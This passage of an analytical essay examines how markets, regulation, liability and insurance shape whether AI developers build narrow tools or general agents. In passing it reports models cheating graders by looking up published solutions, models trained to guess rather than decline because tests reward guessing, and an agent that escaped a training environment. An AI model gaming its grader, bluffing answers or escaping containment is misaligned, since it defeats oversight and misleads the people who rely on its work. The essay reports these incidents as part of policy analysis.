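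Brynjolfsson's later studies found both effects. In *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an AI assistant that suggested replies helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records. Its first version found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

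Other evidence points to smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours. Denmark's labour market is different, and the study ended before today's agents existed. Averages can also hide losses among people who have just started work.

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) question the distinction between AI that automates work and AI that assists workers, because automating one person's skill can assist somebody else. London taxi drivers once had a large advantage because they had memorised the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill and let many more people earn money by driving. On this view, a developer can't tell from a product's design whether it will help workers overall, and trying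 to build only assistants could prevent some of these gains.

Their argument doesn't remove Acemoglu and Restrepo's concern about waste, because so-so automation can displace one group without making another much more capable. Whether AI has this effect depends on how much better or cheaper it makes the work. The coding market gives some reason for optimism, since many customers pay for the most capable models rather than the cheapest acceptable ones.

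### Do buyers pay for reliability?

A model that lacks the answer to a question can decline to answer or guess. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", it takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and finds the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its autumn 2026 reports, including *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, show very large differences between models.

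| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong, which is

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, and answers half of the rest wrongly instead of declining, would give wrong answers to 5% of questions. One that answers 50% correctly and 4% of the rest wrongly would give wrong answers to only 2%, but it would decline to answer 48%. Some customers would reasonably prefer the first model.

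Guessing is sensible when a right answer is worth more than a wrong one costs. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and declining is worth nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

L / (G + L).

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer may do almost no harm, so a model can reasonably guess even when it is unsure. In a legal document where a false citation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, a model should give a citation only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for errors, so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. A developer that wants a high score on such tests has a reason to train its models to guess.

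Customers with more to lose from errors can write stricter tests. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, helped Artificial Analysis design a test in which work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

It is much harder to show that reliability increases sales. Pan and colleagues' interviews showed that businesses value reliability, but Anthropic has been gaining business customers rapidly with models that guess far more often than Google's. Many of those customers are programmers, who can run tests to catch mistakes and let an agent look up facts, so it may matter little to them if a model guesses from memory.

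Prices don't settle the question either. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had a much lower hallucination rate, but it was also better at programming and using a computer, and customers may have been paying for that. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often and had a disappointing reception, but it also differed from its predecessor in other ways.

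A developer could measure whether customers value caution by offering similar customers two versions of one model, one of them trained to decline more often. If customers with the cautious version renewed more often or paid more, that would show that reliability has clear commercial value. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the best evidence suggests that buyers reward finished work, and reward caution mainly where mistakes are expensive and hard to catch.

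### Why a general model is still uneven

General models can do almost any task to some degree, but developers train them most on tasks that many customers will pay for and that a program can grade.

| | Easy to grade automatically | Hard to grade automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **Many paying customers** | Fixing software, updating customer records | Managing staff, planning a company's strategy |
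| **Few paying customers** | Competition mathematics | Writing a wedding speech |

Developers initially trained models heavily on competition mathematics because the answers are easy to check. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought interest in it was now declining, partly because this training improves other skills less than developers would like. Office software has replaced it as a growing area, since it has both paying customers and clear results.

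GPT-6 Astra's results show that progress in one kind of work need not bring equal progress in another, though the scores aren't on a common scale. It scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but on a test of reading long professional documents, it met every requirement in only 31% of attempts. Artificial Analysis also found that in long office projects, its analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but its presentation was worse.

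Grading can create gaps even within a single job. Unit tests check whether a program works, but not whether another engineer could maintain it. A model may also learn to cheat the grader, for example by looking up the published solution. Preventing this takes many rounds of correction, and Barber and Denain's interviewees considered it their most important task.

Gaps in AI abilities can close quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% in September, though OpenAI had also changed two settings in the software used to run the test. But developers have less reason to close a gap if few customers would pay for the improvement. A model may therefore handle a ship surveyor's invoice perfectly but misjudge a photograph of a corroded hull.

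## Could rules and liability make narrower systems the better business?

Laws affect what AI products cost to make and sell, so they can change what developers build. One rule may make a broad or autonomous system so expensive to get approved or insured that a narrower one earns more. Another may forbid a system that customers would still pay for, which gives companies a reason to evade the rule or move abroad.

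### The cost of testing breadth

The forum post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that engineers normally write tests for the jobs their software should do and rerun them all before each release. Writing those tests is much easier for a few jobs than for every job a customer might think of.

Statistics give an idea of the difference. If a system passes n independent tests without an error, its maker can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about

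3 / n.

Showing that errors occur less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 tests. If an expert charges $5 to check each result, testing a system with one job costs $15,000. Showing the same for each of 1,000 jobs would cost $15 million, and the maker would have to pay again for every new model.

A developer could save money by testing 3,000 requests chosen at random from everything users ask. That would show whether the average error rate is low, but the sample would have a 74% chance of missing a use that accounts for one request in 10,000. Users also think of new uses after testing ends.

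A company that spends billions on a model can afford $15 million. Testing becomes a serious obstacle when the law requires proof for each use and the tests involve patients.

### Approval of medical devices

America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use. If a program looks for strokes in brain scans, its maker can compare the program's answers with those of specialists. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly for narrow jobs like this. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the American market made regulated use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

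The FDA's latest position on generative AI medical devices is a discussion paper from August 2026. In announcing it, the FDA (2026) said these devices may carry risks that traditional software and other AI devices do not. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to AI devices. It still has no rules for generative ones. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is not even draft guidance and contains 26 questions.

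Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that the FDA would rate each device on two scales, clinical significance and autonomy. The autonomy scale runs from information that recommends no action to fully autonomous action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Breadth is not one of the scales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supports this approach but wants refinements, according to its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

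The paper also suggests a way to approve broad systems. The FDA would assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with tests that involve no patients and then in clinical use. Examiners test only a sample of a doctor's knowledge, and senior colleagues then supervise the doctor's work. If the FDA accepted similar evidence for AI, specialised devices would lose part of their advantage.

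Developers could also give the FDA confidential "master files" on their general models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling the drug companies that use them. One file could serve many device makers. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Device makers might also have to monitor the general model after approval, which would be difficult if its developer kept changing it.

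Judging products by intended use has the unwanted effect of favouring general products over specialised ones. A company that sells a program to diagnose skin cancer needs approval, while a company that sells a general assistant can say that its product is not for diagnosis. OpenAI said this about the health section of ChatGPT when it launched it in January 2026. People may ask both products about the same mole, but only the maker of the specialised one has to bear the cost of approval.

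The FDA has not said how it will resolve these questions. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

### Liability for harm

A company may also have to pay later for harm caused by a product it sells or uses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The payment was only a few hundred dollars, but the tribunal held that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

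The European Union (EU) is about to make such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so someone harmed by a narrow medical program could also have a claim against the developer of the general model inside it.

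American law varies by state, but one proposal in Congress would require AI developers to take care to prevent "foreseeable harm to users" and to assess risks regularly, according to the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. This duty would probably cost the maker of a general assistant more than the maker of a route planner, because a general assistant could harm users in many more foreseeable ways.

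Liability can change which product earns more. Suppose that each year an agent brings in $100 more per customer than a tool does, but has a one in 2,000 chance of causing $400,000 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $200 per customer. If only a fifth of victims can prove that the company was careless, claims cost it $40 per customer on average, and the agent is still more profitable. If the company has to pay for all the harm, claims cost it $200, and the tool is more profitable.

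The company could also make the agent safer. If the chance of harm fell to one in 5,000, full liability would cost only $80, and the agent would again earn more. Liability favors the product that does the least harm for its price, which is not necessarily the narrow one.

Liability has the least influence on the risk of the largest disasters. A company worth $1.5 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay at most 15% of it, so the threat of lawsuits would not make the company take the full risk into account. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could pay more than the company could.

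### What insurers can price

Insurers can price cover more easily when they know what an AI system should do and how often it fails. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for AI that performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. That works well for a program that sorts claims, but insurers have no single score for judging an assistant that answers any question.

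Some insurers would rather not cover the risks of generative AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A business that loses its cover this way has to buy separate insurance, bear the risk itself or use a different kind of AI.

A shared model also creates a problem for insurers because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the firms' mistakes are independent, it will rarely pay more than $13 million. If all the mistakes come from one fault in a shared model, there is a 1% chance that it will pay $1 billion. The insurer would then need far more money in reserve and would charge higher premiums.

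Selling narrow products does not remove this danger if they all contain the same general model. As Barnett noted, systems descended from a few base models can inherit the same faults. An insurer worried about shared faults should therefore charge firms less if they use a variety of base models, whether their products are narrow or broad.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose even if its training took more.

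Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model could cause harm on a large scale, and its developer has more duties. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens.

A model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does, would cross the higher threshold after training on about 52 trillion tokens. A model the size of Preply's grammar model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, would need about 2,100 trillion. The threshold therefore applies in practice to large models, and a developer could make a small model very capable at a dangerous task without crossing it.

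Other duties depend on how people use AI. The Act classes many uses in hiring, education and credit as high-risk. For a hiring product built on a general model, the main duties are:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Document the model, publish a summary of its training data, have a copyright policy, and inform firms that build on the model |
| Developer of a model above 10²⁵ operations | Also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft |
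| Firm that makes the hiring product | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep records, allow for human oversight, and check that the product complies |
| Employer that uses the product | Follow the instructions, have trained people oversee the product, and tell the people it affects |

The model duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who breach them. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts. Until then, developers of general models have duties that makers of most high-risk products do not.

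The Act directly favours narrow uses by letting a system in a listed field avoid the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a person. A program that sorts job applications by file type would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may also take on the duties of a product's maker, because it is using a general system for a high-risk purpose. A cautious employer therefore has good reason to buy a hiring product from a firm that has already done the testing.

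### Narrow products or narrow models?

That firm can still build its hiring product on a general model. Fine-tuning rarely makes it responsible for the model itself. Under the guidelines, it normally becomes the developer of a new general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Very heavy training for one speciality could exceed that threshold, but Preply's kind of fine-tuning would fall far below it.

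The earlier cost comparison shows what this does to the choice of model. Leaving running costs aside, let M be the cost of duties on the general model, D the cost of duties on every product of either kind, and x any extra testing that a product needs because it contains a general model. The general model is cheaper when

F + M < N·(S − a − x).

D drops out because a firm pays it with either kind of model. Suppose training a general model costs $100 million, adapting it to each product costs $1 million, and developing a specialised system costs $3 million.

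| Rule | Products needed for the general model to break even |
|---|---|
| No duties | 50 |
| $1 million of duties on every product | 50 |
| $20 million of duties on the general model | 60 |
| $1 million of extra testing for each product built on a general model | 100 |
| $2 million of extra testing for each such product | It never does |

The AI Act mostly resembles the second and third rows. It makes narrow products more attractive to customers who want to avoid legal duties, but gives firms little reason to replace the underlying general model. Even the duties on that model add little to each firm's costs, because the model's developer can spread the expense across all its customers. The FDA's idea of monitoring the underlying model is closer to the last two rows, and could make a real difference if the monitoring proved expensive.

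### The case for tool AI

Some researchers want governments to prevent the building of general autonomous systems above a certain level of ability. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argue that people can get most of what they want from AI, including new medicines and safer cars, with tools they know how to control.

Tegmark compares AI with medicine. Drug companies have to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it, and the first company to succeed wins the market. If AI developers had to show they could control a system before selling it, they would compete to prove control. Such a rule would change what is profitable, provided regulators could recognise good evidence. Because systems with many uses are so difficult to test, a tool for one purpose would probably win approval sooner.

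Aguirre thinks the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely capable at its job but neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless taxi is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would allow systems like these but impose strict liability on those that combine all three properties, so their makers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Anyone injured could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Aguirre would also limit training to 10²⁷ operations and a running system to 10²⁰ operations per second.

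The liability rule would change profits in the same way as in the hypothetical case of an agent that had to pay for all the harm it caused. The limits on computation would not, because developers and investors would still expect customers to pay for a system above the limit. RAND's estimate of the output an economy would lose without agents suggests that the temptation to exceed the limit could be enormous, though the estimate assumes that the agents are safe.

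Tegmark and Aguirre's argument is stronger for narrow uses than for AI that can do almost everything under human control. Because a strong tool is so easy to turn into an agent, as Tallinn pointed out, a government would have to regulate both the model and the software that lets it act.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed banning AI that could "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. But according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced would ban systems that outperform humans in most tasks. It would also ban systems that can plan and carry out the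 destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Developers of advanced AI would then have to obtain a charter, submit their plans before development, and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the sponsors' summary describes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

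The most awkward part of the bill is its ban on systems with "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of these is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by that description the bill would outlaw models that businesses already use.

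A supporter could answer that the sponsors mean to stop the most advanced work, and that a court might read "automate" to mean automating the whole research process. But Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI, and a company facing a prison sentence would want to know exactly which systems were legal. The wording does not reliably protect narrow systems either, because a program that only designs better AI chips might greatly accelerate AI research without being general.

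Some supporters of regulation also oppose the bill. In the Senate in 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for an AI agency, and he accepts that the world may need a temporary pause. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a permanent ban that applies only in the United States.

The bill would not change customer demand, but severe penalties could still make the forbidden systems unprofitable. If a company worth $1.5 trillion had a 10% chance of being caught and shut down, breaking the law would cost it an expected $150 billion. The funding ban would also apply to investors. Developers would have a reason to spend money on meeting the department's standards for systems it could approve. The department could never approve superintelligence, so fear of punishment would be the only incentive not to build it.

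Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence poses little threat to developers for now. It is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies support it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### Agreed limits on capability

The companies have begun to discuss limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accept that competition drives progress but call for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

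OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, perplexity is

e^(average of −ln p).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. At one in four, its perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published its own figures a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

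On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The measure leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

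*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how much progress a limit would miss. Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models. If that held at the frontier, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a fixed limit, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly, because developers under a limit would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

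Those methods include training on simulated office work and programming, which have many paying customers. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore make models less broadly knowledgeable but better agents than they would otherwise have been. That would be a poor result for anyone mainly worried about autonomy.

An agreement would make a cautious company less likely to lose customers to a faster rival. OpenAI said it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from a training environment. But Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the earlier example of two competing firms, each gained by cutting corners even when it was certain that the other would be careful. Altman and Brockman's limits would change that only if a company that broke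 them faced consequences, such as a fine or the loss of customers or access to chips. Rivals that agree to hold back products may also need an exemption from competition law.

### Rivals abroad

A rule about what companies may sell can treat foreign and domestic firms alike. The AI Act applies to any developer that sells in the EU, so an American company gains no advantage there by training its model at home. It can still keep a product out of the EU, as Apple has done with Siri AI, if complying would cost more than the sales there are worth.

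A national ban on development is more exposed to foreign competition, because companies elsewhere could build the banned system and sell it in other countries. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Donald Trump, who opposes international control of AI, said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". In the race models, too, taking more care makes a developer more likely to lose to a less careful rival.

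The sponsors would respond by seeking international agreements and using export controls to slow development elsewhere. Tegmark adds that each government has its own reason to stop its companies from building something it could not control, whatever other governments do. That argument works only if leaders believe the system would be uncontrollable. A leader who expects a very powerful but obedient weapon will see a reason to build it first.

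### Joining permitted systems together

Even a well-enforced ban might not cover agents that customers assemble from legal products. Suppose a law allows a coding program, a web browser, a payment service and a planner that only writes lists of steps. A programmer could write a short loop that sends each step of the plan to the right service and returns the result to the planner. The four products would then act as one agent with a wide range of abilities, which is one reason Drexler saw no bright line between safe services and dangerous agents.

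Limits on training computation have the same weakness. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would all stay below the 10²⁵ threshold, although together they would use nine times that amount. The combination might still be worse than one large model, for the reasons Ngo gave, but banning the large model would make the combination more valuable to customers.

A regulator could make whoever combines the parts responsible for the result, much as the AI Act can do when an employer uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose. That works for a company with an office and a product to sell, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone running open-weight models on a private computer, although Aguirre's limit on the computation used to run AI might keep such a system small. The phrase "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's early summary would cover more cases, but it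 would forbid more ordinary software as the parts became easier to combine.
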